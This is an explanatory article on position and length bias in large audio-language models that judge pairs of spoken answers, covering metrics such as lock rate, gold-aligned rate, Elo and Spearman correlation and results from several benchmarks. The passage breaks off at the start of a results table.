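# Position bias and length bias when large audio-language models judge speech responses

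## What is an audio judge, and how does it compare two spoken answers?

A large audio-language model (LALM) is a language model that takes audio and text as input and answers in text, and sometimes in speech. Developers of voice assistants and speech synthesis systems use LALMs as audio judges. The judge receives two spoken answers to the same request and decides which is better. Two well-known biases can distort this decision. Position bias is a tendency to prefer the answer in one position, first or second, regardless of which answer is there. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to prefer the longer answer more than its quality warrants. Either bias can move a system up or down a ranking even when its speech hasn't changed.

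An LALM has three components, as Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*. An acoustic encoder turns sound into numerical representations, an alignment projector maps these into a form that a language model can process alongside text, and the language model, or "backbone", does the reasoning and writes the output. Some LALMs can also speak, but as judges they normally only write. Most audio judges are general-purpose models given a judging prompt. Others are trained further for the job, like the judge in *SpeechCritic* (2026), which learned from a limited set of human preferences to compare speech across languages.

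### Why developers use a model to listen

The traditional measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating, usually from 1 to 5, that listeners give a clip. Collecting these ratings takes time. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,645 difficult texts for speech synthesisers, and one system's recordings of them run to about seven hours. A single listener would need about seventy hours to hear ten systems. Some of the texts also mix English with phrases from 15 other languages, so listeners would need to know an unusual number of languages.

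Listeners also disagree with each other. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, asked four people per task to rate how well voice systems followed instructions about style. The average correlation between two raters was 0.596, where 1 is perfect agreement, and only 0.253 for role-played dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge, agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.640 on the first task and 0.319 on the dialogues.

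A cheaper alternative is to transcribe the answers and give the text to an ordinary language model, but this loses tone, pace and emphasis. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge working from transcripts cannot detect sarcasm or emotion. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar problem with the user's speech, where the same words can call for a different reply when the speaker sounds hesitant or frustrated.

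However, a judge that receives the audio doesn't necessarily use it. Chandra and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with transcripts alone and with audio, and compared its verdicts with the original human labels on two benchmarks. On SpeakBench, the transcript-only version matched the labels in 59.8% of cases and the audio version in 51.4%. On S2S-Arena, both matched about 79%. Chandra and colleagues argue that the original labels gave too much weight to the words, so they collected new labels that rated content, voice quality and delivery separately. On delivery, the audio judge agreed with the new labels 21.4% of the time on SpeakBench and 37.7% on S2S-Arena. Random guessing among the four possible labels would give 25%.

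### One comparison from start to finish

*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpeakBench, a benchmark that uses pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives two answers and picks one or declares a tie. Each of its 82 instructions asks for both content and a manner of speaking, such as "Tell a bedtime story about a robot using a whispering voice."

A speech synthesiser first turns the instruction into audio. Two voice systems receive that recording, and each answers aloud. The judge then gets a written prompt, the spoken instruction and the two answers, one in the first slot and one in the second.

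The prompt tells the judge to consider whether the content does what the user asked and how well the tone, emotion, style and pacing match the request. It also warns about answers that describe a tone instead of producing it. For example, an answer that claims excitement in a flat voice should rank below one that sounds excited. The judge has to work out what the instruction requires, assess each answer against that, and compare the answers before deciding. The prompt also tells it to avoid position bias and disregard length, but this may have little effect. In an early test on text, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) put a similar instruction in GPT-4's prompt, and swapping the order of the answers still changed verdicts.

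The judge's output has two fields, one for its reasoning and one for a label of "1", "2" or "tie". For the bedtime story, the judge might write that the first answer stays in a whisper while the second drifts back to a normal voice, and then give the label "1". The ranking uses only the label. The reasoning is meant to make the model analyse the answers before it decides, and to let a person see the reasons for the verdict afterwards.

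Other pipelines follow the same pattern but differ in the details. Manku and colleagues also ask the judge to score each clip from 0 to 3 and to give reasoning tied to timestamps. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechParaling-Bench*, do much the same with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The rule for ties also varies, and this matters more. The SpeakBench prompt asks the judge to use ties sparingly, only when it cannot choose a winner, while the *SpeechCritic* prompt requires a tie unless there is a concrete audible difference. If a judge must name a winner between two near-equal answers, slot or length can more easily decide the result, so knowing the tie rule helps in interpreting any figure for bias.

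### Concatenated and separate input

The model can receive the two clips as separate inputs or as one concatenated input. With separate input, each answer is its own audio file, usually identified by a line of text. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) uses separate input and sends both clips in a single call as "Audio A" and "Audio B", which rules out models that accept only one clip at a time. With concatenated input, software joins the clips into one audio stream and marks the boundaries with a pause or a tone. In the SpeakBench version, the stream contains the instruction, then the first answer, then the second.

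Manakul and colleagues tried concatenation because they suspected that LALMs follow one unbroken stream more easily than alternating audio and text. The format can affect accuracy and is also relevant to position bias, so *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two set-ups. In both formats, one answer always comes before the other.

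### Comparing two answers or scoring one

The alternative to pairwise comparison is pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores one answer without hearing another. Chiang and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 for style instructions. A 1 means that the speech does not follow the given text. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that it follows the text and shows none, a few, most or all of the requested style elements. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer by averaging seven to nine yes-or-no criteria, and also includes a separate pairwise test.

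*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a study of text judges, describes the trade-off between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. Pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison handles both problems better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. SpeakBench covers 13 systems, which make 78 pairs. Comparing every pair on all 82 instructions would take 6,396 judgements, against 1,066 for scoring each answer once. Many benchmarks therefore compare every system with one fixed baseline only, which for SpeakBench means 984 judgements.

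Researchers disagree about whether comparing pairs or scoring answers one at a time (pointwise scoring) is easier to do well. Liu and colleagues prefer pairs because a relative preference is less subjective than an absolute score. Chiang and colleagues chose pointwise scoring because picking the better of two equally bad answers is hard even for people. Pointwise scoring is also an obvious candidate remedy for position bias because it has no first or second slot.

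### How verdicts become a ranking

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. With a fixed baseline and ties worth half a win, the formula that Manku and colleagues use is:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / number of comparisons

A system with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses has a win rate of 50%, level with the baseline. Speech developers now report win rates for their own products. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a win rate of 81.88%, and the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) reports 49.2% for the best version of its system. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts as the baseline. The gap between them is not a direct measure of quality, because a win rate also depends on the judge, baseline and prompts, and Fish Audio first had another model rewrite the benchmark's texts to include more explicit instructions.

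Where systems meet each other instead of a baseline, developers often use an Elo rating, which comes from chess. It is a score computed from wins and losses, in which a rating gap corresponds to an expected win rate. For systems A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating becomes:

R_A (new) = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

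Here S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Du and colleagues start every system at 1000 and set K to 4, a low value meant to limit the effect of noisy verdicts. When two systems have equal ratings, E_A is 0.5 and the winner gains 2 points. If A starts 100 points ahead, its expected score is 0.64, so a win adds 1.44 points and a loss subtracts 2.56. In their test with human listeners, the overall ratings ran from 938 to 1049. If those ratings are accurate, the top system would beat the bottom one about 65% of the time.

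To check an audio judge, researchers compare its ranking with one made from human verdicts. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without tied ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Manakul and colleagues ranked their 13 systems with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, taking a majority vote over three specialised prompts, and compared the result with a ranking from 508 human judgements. Seven systems had the same rank in both. The other six were as follows, where ASR stands for an added speech recogniser and TTS for an added speech synthesiser:

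| System | Human rank | Judge's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio + ASR + TTS | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash + ASR + TTS | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| ASR + Llama 3 + TTS | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2-Audio + TTS | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-Omni | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Typhoon2-Audio + TTS | 11 | 9 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192 / 2,184, or about 0.91. That is high even though one system rose four places. The coefficient depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure how far apart the systems are or how many individual verdicts were wrong.

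### The two biases in judges of text

Both biases were known in models that judge text before anyone tested for them in audio. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked three models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%, and most inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. The test was hard because the answers were very similar. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that each contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both chose the longer version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 chose it only 8.7% of the time.

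Padding is an artificial case, and a naturally longer answer may well be better. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) therefore judged GPT-4's choices against human ones. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one.

Newer text judges still show both biases, though these vary by model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges saw each pair of summaries in both orders and had to choose one each time. They picked the same position both times for between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

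### Other meanings of "position bias"

The audio literature also uses "position bias" to mean the effect of where unsafe content appears in a conversation. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) study models that rate the safety of spoken conversations. They took 100 harmless dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced one turn at a time with unsafe content, which produced 24,000 variants. The judge gives each dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1 without comparing it to another, so there is no pair to swap. Position bias here is the judge's performance when the unsafe content comes in a later turn, minus its performance when that content comes in the first. Performance can mean, for instance, how far the safety score drops below that of the harmless originals.

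Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, apply the same name to multiple-choice tests, in which the LALM answers the questions instead of judging responses. They moved the correct option between A, B, C and D for six models, and the accuracy of the most sensitive one, Phi-4-Multimodal, shifted by nearly 24%. A model could do well on both of these tests and still favour whichever of two spoken answers it received first.

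## How are position bias and length bias measured?

The usual test for position bias is an order swap, in which the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their positions reversed the second time. A judge that responds only to the speech will pick the same answer both times. If it picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

Suppose that researchers know which answer is better and that the judge cannot declare a tie. A pair can then turn out in four ways:

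| Better answer in first slot | Better answer in second slot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks first | Judge picks second | Right both times |
| Judge picks second | Judge picks first | Wrong both times |
| Judge picks first | Judge picks first | Locked on the first slot |
| Judge picks second | Judge picks second | Locked on the second slot |

### Lock rate and gold-aligned rate

*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* defines the position-lock rate, l, as the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same slot in both orders. The gold-aligned rate, g, is the share of presentations, across both orders, in which the judge picks the better answer. To know which answer is better, the researchers use human MOS ratings or choose pairs with an obvious difference, such as a clean recording and a noisy one.

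A locked pair always produces one correct pick and one wrong pick, because the better answer is in the chosen slot exactly once. An unlocked pair produces two correct picks or two wrong ones. If c is the share of unlocked pairs that the judge decides correctly, then:

g = 0.5 × l + (1 − l) × c

Here are the values for three imaginary judges:

| Judge | l | c | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
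| Flips a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the first slot | 1 | no unlocked pairs | 0.5 |

A judge that flips a coin picks the same slot in both presentations of a pair half the time, so it locks on half the pairs. It gets half of the remaining pairs right by chance. A judge that always picks the first slot has the same g, because the better answer is in the first slot in half the presentations. Neither judge is useful, but g alone doesn't distinguish them.

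A lock rate is just as hard to interpret without the gold-aligned rate, g. In a 2026 test on 60 pairs of clips with human naturalness ratings, Gemini 3 Flash with concatenated input and GPT-Audio with separate input both had a lock rate of 0.42, but g was 0.69 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.49 for GPT-Audio. Solving the formula for c gives about 0.83 and 0.48, respectively. When Gemini 3 Flash picked the same clip in both orders, it was usually the one people had rated more natural, while GPT-Audio did no better than chance.

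A judge can have a fairly low lock rate and still judge badly. With concatenated input, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct locked on 38% of pairs of clean and noisy recordings, but its g was only 0.26. That makes c about 0.11, so in nearly nine out of ten unlocked pairs it chose the noisy recording in both orders.

The two rates also help separate errors that an order swap can detect from errors that it can't. A judge with l = 0.5 and c = 1 has a g of 0.75, and so does a judge with l = 0 and c = 0.75. All of the first judge's mistakes involve verdicts that change with the order. The second judge is consistently wrong on a quarter of the pairs, which only a comparison with human verdicts or another reference would reveal.

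The formula is exact only if the judge picks a slot every time, so ties and unreadable replies need their own rule. For example, if the judge declares a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other, its verdicts are inconsistent but don't count as a lock.

### Inconsistency is not the same as a lean

The lock rate is l = f + s, where f is the share of pairs locked on the first slot and s is the share locked on the second. The judge's directional lean is f − s, which is positive when the judge leans towards the first slot.

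Two measures of position bias are common. The accuracy gap is the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first, minus its accuracy when the better answer comes second. The preference difference is the share of presentations in which the judge picks the first slot, minus the share in which it picks the second. In a full order-swap test without ties, both equal the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first slot in both orders, minus the share in which it picks the second slot in both orders.

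Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It is right both times on 60 pairs and wrong both times on 10. On the other 30, it picks the same slot in both orders, the first slot for 20 pairs and the second for 10, so its lock rate is 30%. Its accuracy is 80% when the better answer comes first and 70% when it comes second, a gap of 10 points. The average of these two accuracies, g, is 75%. The judge picks the first slot in 110 of the 200 presentations, or 55%, and the second in 45%, also a difference of 10 points.

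A judge can be very inconsistent without favoring either slot. If a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, at random and regardless of slot, it will pick the first slot in both orders for 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs and the second slot in both orders for another 16%. Its lock rate is therefore 32%. Real judges can vary in this way too, because language models often generate text partly at random. One control is to repeat the same order and count how often the verdict changes. Another is greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. *ParaPairAudioBench* uses greedy decoding for four of its five judges.

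Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, report inconsistency and lean separately for twelve text judges. Their position score counts +1 for each pick of the first slot, −1 for each pick of the second and 0 for each tie, and averages these over both orders. Three of the judges show why both measures are needed:

| Text judge | Same verdict in both orders | Locked on first slot | Locked on second slot | Position score |
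|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | +0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | −0.07 |

Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini are about equally inconsistent, but only GPT-4o-mini clearly favours one slot. Most of Qwen3-32B's verdict changes were between a tie and a winner, which happened on about 21% of pairs. GPT-5 was the most consistent of the three, but it favoured the second slot more than Qwen3-32B did. Favouring a slot is a particular problem when one system always occupies the same slot, because it helps or harms that system every time. Inconsistency that favours neither slot still makes verdicts less informative.

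"Position bias" can mean either a judge's lean toward one slot or its tendency to switch preference when the order changes. Manakul and colleagues report separate shares for the first and second slots in their main results, which makes a lean visible. In an appendix on task difficulty, they use "positional bias" for the share of all cases in which the judge's preference switches with the order. A judge could have a switching rate of 30% with a strong lean toward one slot or with no lean.

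### Identical clips and single presentations

Another way to test for position bias is to give the judge two copies of the same clip. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts* does this and reports how often the judge picks the first slot. Without position bias, this rate should be about 0.5 over many clips. A rate far from 0.5 shows which slot the judge favors when the clips don't differ. The lock rate isn't useful for this test because swapping identical clips changes nothing, so a deterministic judge would lock on every pair.

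Testing a judge on two identical clips doesn't measure how often it defaults to its preferred slot when the clips differ. Audio Flamingo 3 picked the first of two identical clips every time, but its lock rate was only 0.10 on pairs with one angry and one neutral clip.

Du and colleagues define the preference difference as the share of comparisons won by the first answer minus the share won by the second, so researchers can calculate it without swapping the order. Presenting each pair only once takes fewer judgments, but it gives no lock rate. A judge that locks on the first slot for half the pairs and on the second for the other half would have a preference difference of zero, despite locking on every pair.

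Showing each pair in only one order can also make it hard to distinguish position bias from quality, if the better answers are in one slot more often. In the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators who had a preference chose response A in 58% to 64% of cases on four of the five criteria. Response A may have been better more often, or the annotators may have been biased towards it. Either way, a judge that agreed with them perfectly would seem to favour the first slot by 16 to 28 percentage points in the original order. Showing every pair in both orders removes this imbalance, and assigning slots at random removes it on average.

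Small differences can also be due to chance. Du and colleagues calculate a 95% Wilson interval for each preference rate. If the judge picks the first slot x times in n comparisons, and z = 1.96, the interval is:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

A judge that picks the first slot in 530 of 1,000 comparisons has a preference difference of 6 percentage points (53% minus 47%). The 95% confidence interval for its first-slot rate is 49.9% to 56.1%, which just includes 50%, so the judge may have no position bias. Du and colleagues also use a permutation test, which shuffles the slot labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

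The Wilson interval assumes that comparisons are independent, which isn't true in an order-swap test because each pair appears twice. It is better to resample whole pairs, keeping both verdicts together, and recalculate the lean each time.

### Two traps in ParaPairAudioBench

*ParaPairAudioBench* uses the gap between two accuracy figures. Acc@A is the judge's accuracy when the better clip is always in position A, and Acc@B is its accuracy when the better clip is always in position B. Unusually, both figures also include tie pairs, for which the correct verdict is that neither clip is better. These pairs have no better clip to move, so they can make the gap look smaller than it is.

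Suppose that a judge is right on 80% of the non-tie pairs when the better clip comes first and on 60% when it comes second. On tie pairs it is right 10% of the time in either order. The gap on non-tie pairs is 20 points. For speaking style, however, the benchmark has 720 tie pairs and 720 non-tie pairs, so Acc@A would be 45% and Acc@B 35%, a gap of only 10 points. If accuracy on tie pairs is the same in both runs, then:

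reported gap = gap on non-tie pairs × (non-tie pairs / all pairs)

The gap therefore shrinks by half for style, age and gender, and by slightly more for emphasis, where 415 of 860 pairs are non-tie. Speaking rate has no tie pairs, so its gap keeps its full size. This makes it risky to compare gaps across criteria or with gaps from a benchmark that leaves ties out.

The definition of consistency can also be misleading. *ParaPairAudioBench* defines it as the share of pairs for which the judge makes "the same decision" in both orders, and lists the possible decisions as A, B and tie. If this is taken literally, a judge that always answers "A" would be perfectly consistent, even though it picks a different clip in each order. For non-tie pairs, this measure would be the same as the lock rate. The more usual method is to map each letter back to its clip and then check whether the judge picked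 the same clip in both orders.

The results suggest that the benchmark does map the letters back to the responses before computing consistency. SpeechJudge-7B has the largest accuracy gap of the five judges and the lowest consistency, whereas under the literal definition a strong lean toward one position would tend to raise its consistency. The benchmark also reports the share of pairs on which a judge is both consistent and correct, and a judge that gives the same letter twice on a non-tie pair cannot be correct both times. Still, anyone reusing the figures should check the calculation in the published code.

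### Three ways to measure length bias

Researchers can test for position bias by swapping the order of the answers, which leaves the answers themselves unchanged. They can't test for length bias in the same way, because making an answer longer changes its words or its delivery. They therefore need some other standard for how often a fair judge would pick the longer answer.

Manakul and colleagues measure length bias using spoken versions of text conversations. They select pairs of answers that humans rated as equal and in which one transcript is at least five tokens longer than the other. A judge without length bias should declare a tie or pick the longer and shorter answers about equally often. They apply this test only to judgements of content, because in judgements of voice a longer answer may also contain harder words or different intonation.

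Testing only pairs that people rated as equal removes the most obvious differences in quality. But these ties make up about 20% of the data, so the result may not apply to pairs with a clear winner. If the human raters also favor longer answers, they may rate two answers as equal when the longer one is slightly worse, and a judge that picked the shorter one would then be right.

Du and colleagues use all pairs and subtract the rate at which the judge picks the shorter answer from the rate at which it picks the longer one:

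length score = long preference rate − short preference rate

This score is simple, but a positive value isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since the longer answers may be better. Du and colleagues calculate the same score for human listeners, who also choose the longer answer more often. However, they collected the human and model verdicts separately, with 1,602 human comparisons in total and about 500 per dimension for the judges that received audio. So the difference between human and judge scores may partly reflect different pairs of answers.

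Mikhailov and colleagues avoid this by comparing the judge with humans on the same pairs:

excess preference for length = judge's long preference rate − human long preference rate

In one study, text judges picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons on average, 4.7 points more than humans did (60.2%). The study used verdicts from both orders of presentation, which helps keep position bias out of the result. Otherwise, a judge that favours the first response could appear to favour length if more of the longer responses came first.

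The excess shows whether a judge favours length more than people do. If people also favour length more than quality warrants, the subtraction hides the bias they share with the judge. Mikhailov and colleagues also point out that length and content vary together, so the excess could come from another feature common in longer responses, such as more detail.

The three methods can give very different figures for the same judge. For example, suppose humans compare 100 pairs of answers, preferring the longer answer in 50 and the shorter one in 30, and rating the other 20 pairs as equal. Across all 100 pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 60 times and the shorter one 35 times, and declares 5 ties. On the 20 pairs that humans rated equal, it picks the longer answer 12 times and the shorter one 5 times.

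| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs rated equal by humans | 12/20 − 5/20 | +35 points |
| Long minus short, all pairs | 60% − 35% | +25 points |
| Judge minus humans, same pairs | 60% − 50% | +10 points |

These results are all valid, but they measure different things, so a judge with +25 on one measure is not necessarily more biased than a judge with +10 on another.

### Words, tokens and seconds

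The length of a written answer is fairly easy to define. Mikhailov and colleagues count the pieces of text between spaces, which are roughly words. The length of a spoken answer can mean the number of words in its transcript or its duration, and an answer with more words doesn't always last longer. Manakul and colleagues measure length in transcript tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Du and colleagues report it in seconds. "Tokens" can be ambiguous because many LALMs also divide the sound into tokens, whose number usually depends on duration.

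Speaking rate connects the two kinds of length:

duration = number of words / words per second

The length of a spoken answer can be measured in words or in seconds, and the answer with more words may not last longer. Suppose one answer has 60 words and lasts 20 seconds, while another has 50 words and lasts 25 seconds because its speaker talks more slowly. A judge that picks the first answer has chosen the longer one by word count but the shorter one by duration. Pauses can have the same effect, since they add seconds but no words.

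Counting words measures speaking rate only roughly because some words take much longer to say than others. In a separate test of whether judges can tell which clip is faster, Manakul and colleagues divide the number of phonemes (individual speech sounds) by the clip's duration. This makes it fairer to compare an answer full of short words with one full of long technical terms.

To find out whether word count or duration influences a judge, researchers can look at pairs like the one above, in which the answer with more words is the shorter recording. They can also hold the words constant, as in the speaking-rate pairs in *ParaPairAudioBench*, which have identical transcripts at different speeds. That benchmark asks the judge which clip better matches a requested pace. If researchers asked which answer is better instead, a preference for the slower clip couldn't come from extra words or information.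 It could still be a reasonable preference for clearer speech, so they would also need to ask human listeners about the same clips.

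## Do audio judges favour the first or the second answer?

Order affects most of the audio judges that researchers have tested, but some favour the first answer and others the second. A single judge can also favour different positions on different tasks. In 2025, GPT-4o-Audio tended to pick the first clip when asked which of two clips sounded better, and the second when asked which was faster. The size of the effect also varies. One judge picked the same position in both orders for only 5% of pairs in its best task, while another did so for every pair in four tasks.

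Most of the evidence comes from four experiments. Manakul, Gan and colleagues first released their test in July 2025 and published the final version in *AudioJudge* (2026). Du and colleagues (2025) measured which answer position three models and human listeners favoured. *ParaPairAudioBench* added five judges in June 2026, and *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* covered six in July 2026. The experiments use different measures, so their figures often can't be compared directly.

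### Spoken conversations

Manakul and colleagues built their largest test of answer order from Chatbot Arena, a collection of written conversations in which people had compared the answers of two chatbots. They kept the two-turn conversations from a set of 33,000 and used GPT-4o-mini to remove those that didn't suit speech. A synthesiser then read out the question and both answers in voices drawn at random from a set of 12. This produced about 7,800 items, and the researchers picked 1,000 of them at random.

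The original human votes were about text, so the prompt told the judges to ignore the voices and compare only the content. Each judge received the pairs in both orders, with every clip as a separate audio file, and could declare a tie. The judges were versions from 2024 and 2025, including the December 2024 preview of GPT-4o-Audio. These are the shares of pairs on which each one locked:

| Judge | Locked on first slot | Locked on second slot | Lock rate | Lean towards first |
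|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.3% | 5.1% | 23.4% | +13.2 points |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 8.9% | 4.3% | 13.2% | +4.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3% | 5.3% | 12.6% | +2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5% | 7.6% | 15.1% | −0.1 points |

Gemini 1.5 Flash had by far the strongest preference for one slot. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no detectable overall preference, but it chose the same slot after the answers were swapped on more pairs than GPT-4o-Audio or Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Those choices were split almost evenly between the first and second slots.

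Manakul and colleagues report that the other three judges favour the first slot by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05). The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. If the test used all 1,000 pairs, this judge locked on the first slot for 73 pairs and on the second for 53, and a two-sided sign test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.09. The differences for GPT-4o-Audio (89 and 43) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (183 and 51) would be much less likely to arise by chance.

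The reported stability rates are 76.6% of pairs for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 87.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89.8% for GPT-4o-Audio. Both Gemini figures equal 100% minus the lock rate. The same subtraction for GPT-4o-Audio gives 86.8%, so either the 89.8% or the lock rates contain an error. If 86.8% is correct, the most stable of the three judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash, not GPT-4o-Audio.

The subtraction also suggests that "stable" is defined broadly here. A change between a tie and a winner isn't a lock, so the pair would count as stable. The share of pairs with exactly the same verdict in both orders could therefore be lower than these figures, though perhaps not by much, because the prompt asked for ties only as a last resort.

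Du and colleagues found position biases of a similar size using a different design. In their MTalk-Bench arena, a listener hears the user's side of a spoken dialogue and the answers of two unnamed voice systems. The listener is shown which ability is being tested, such as recognising emotion, then picks the better answer and explains the choice. The arena pairs systems with similar Elo ratings, so many of the comparisons are hard.

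In total, 213 people made 1,912 comparisons. They were university students and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and they couldn't leave a page before the audio had had time to finish. After removing careless or off-topic votes, the researchers kept 1,602: 584 on the meaning of what the systems said, 555 on tone and emotion, and 463 on background sound. Three models then did the same task as judges, with about 500 audio comparisons in each of these areas:

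| Evaluator | Picked first answer | 95% interval | Lean towards first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.37% | 50.51% to 54.22% | +4.74 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 51.45% | 49.58% to 53.31% | +2.89 points |
| Human listeners | 49.12% | 46.35% to 51.89% | −1.76 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 48.52% | 46.63% to 50.42% | −2.96 points |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a statistically significant lean, and only its interval excludes 50%. GPT-4o Realtime and Qwen-Omni-Turbo may have small leans in opposite directions, or none.

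Even the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less certain than it looks. Its interval is narrow enough to imply nearly 2,800 comparisons, but Du and colleagues describe only about 1,500 audio comparisons. The judges also compared transcripts, so the figures may combine audio and transcript comparisons. With 1,500 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 5 points, slightly more than the model's lean of 4.74. The human interval also includes a lean of nearly 4 points towards the first answer, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have leaned more than people do.

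Du and colleagues don't describe an order swap, so their figures are weak evidence about consistency. In a swap test without ties, the lock rate is at least as large as the lean, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would lock on at least roughly 5% of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no lean in the test by Manakul and colleagues but still locked on 15% of pairs, so Qwen-Omni-Turbo's small lean doesn't guarantee stable verdicts.

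### One judge, opposite leans

The effects were larger when Manakul and colleagues asked about the sound of the speech. They ran five more order tests, all with GPT-4o-Audio and again with separate files. Four required the judge to name a winner, while the fifth, which used SpeakBench, allowed ties.

| Task | Locked on first slot | Locked on second slot | Lock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster of two clips by the same speaker | 1.1% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
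| Better quality, synthetic English (SOMOS) | 33.5% | 5.0% | 38.5% |
| Better quality, Mandarin with added noise (TMHINTQ) | 32.5% | 6.0% | 38.5% |
| Better quality, synthetic Thai (ThaiMOS) | 15.0% | 15.5% | 30.5% |
| Better answer to a style instruction (SpeakBench) | 9.8% | 12.5% | 22.3% |

The speaking-rate test used 187 pairs, and each of the three quality tests used 200. On speaking rate, GPT-4o-Audio chose the same slot in both orders for 50.3% of pairs, and almost all of these locks were on the second slot. Random guessing would give almost the same lock rate but would split the locks equally between the slots. Across both orders of all pairs, GPT-4o-Audio called the second clip faster about 74% of the time. Its accuracy was 46.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

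On SOMOS the lean was in the opposite direction, but the accuracy figure doesn't show it. GPT-4o-Audio chose the clip with the higher human rating 70.5% of the time, and two human annotators who did the same task scored 71.0%. However, the model's choice depended on the order of the clips for 38.5% of pairs, so the similar accuracy isn't enough to show that it could replace the annotators. The clips in every pair differed by more than one point in average human rating, so the differences weren't especially subtle.

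ThaiMOS is a case of inconsistency without a lean. GPT-4o-Audio locked on 30.5% of these pairs, almost equally on the two slots.

The quality tests didn't allow ties, so they differ from the Chatbot Arena one in more than content and sound. A judge that must choose has more opportunities to lock. The higher lock rates therefore don't prove that sound is harder to judge, although Manakul and colleagues argue that difficulty plays a part.

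### From almost no locks to nothing but locks

*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts* tested newer judges and found a much wider range. Two are closed models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-Audio 1.5. The other four have downloadable weights: Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral Small and two versions of Qwen3-Omni, one trained to follow instructions ("Instruct") and one trained to reason at length before answering ("Thinking").

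The researchers chose tasks with a known answer. For cleanness, they paired 40 clean recordings with noisy ones in which the noise was as strong as the speech. For emotion, they used 30 pairs of an angry and a neutral clip, and asked for the emotional one. For naturalness, they used 60 pairs of clips whose average human ratings were at least one point apart, with a mean gap of about 1.7. For the speaker task, they gave the judge 100 sets of a reference recording and two candidates, and asked which candidate had the same speaker as the reference.

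Each judge did every comparison in both orders. In the main test, software joined the clips into one stream with a short tone between them. These are the lock rates, with a last column from a separate test with two identical clips:

| Judge | Cleanness | Emotion | Naturalness | Speaker | Picked first of two identical clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
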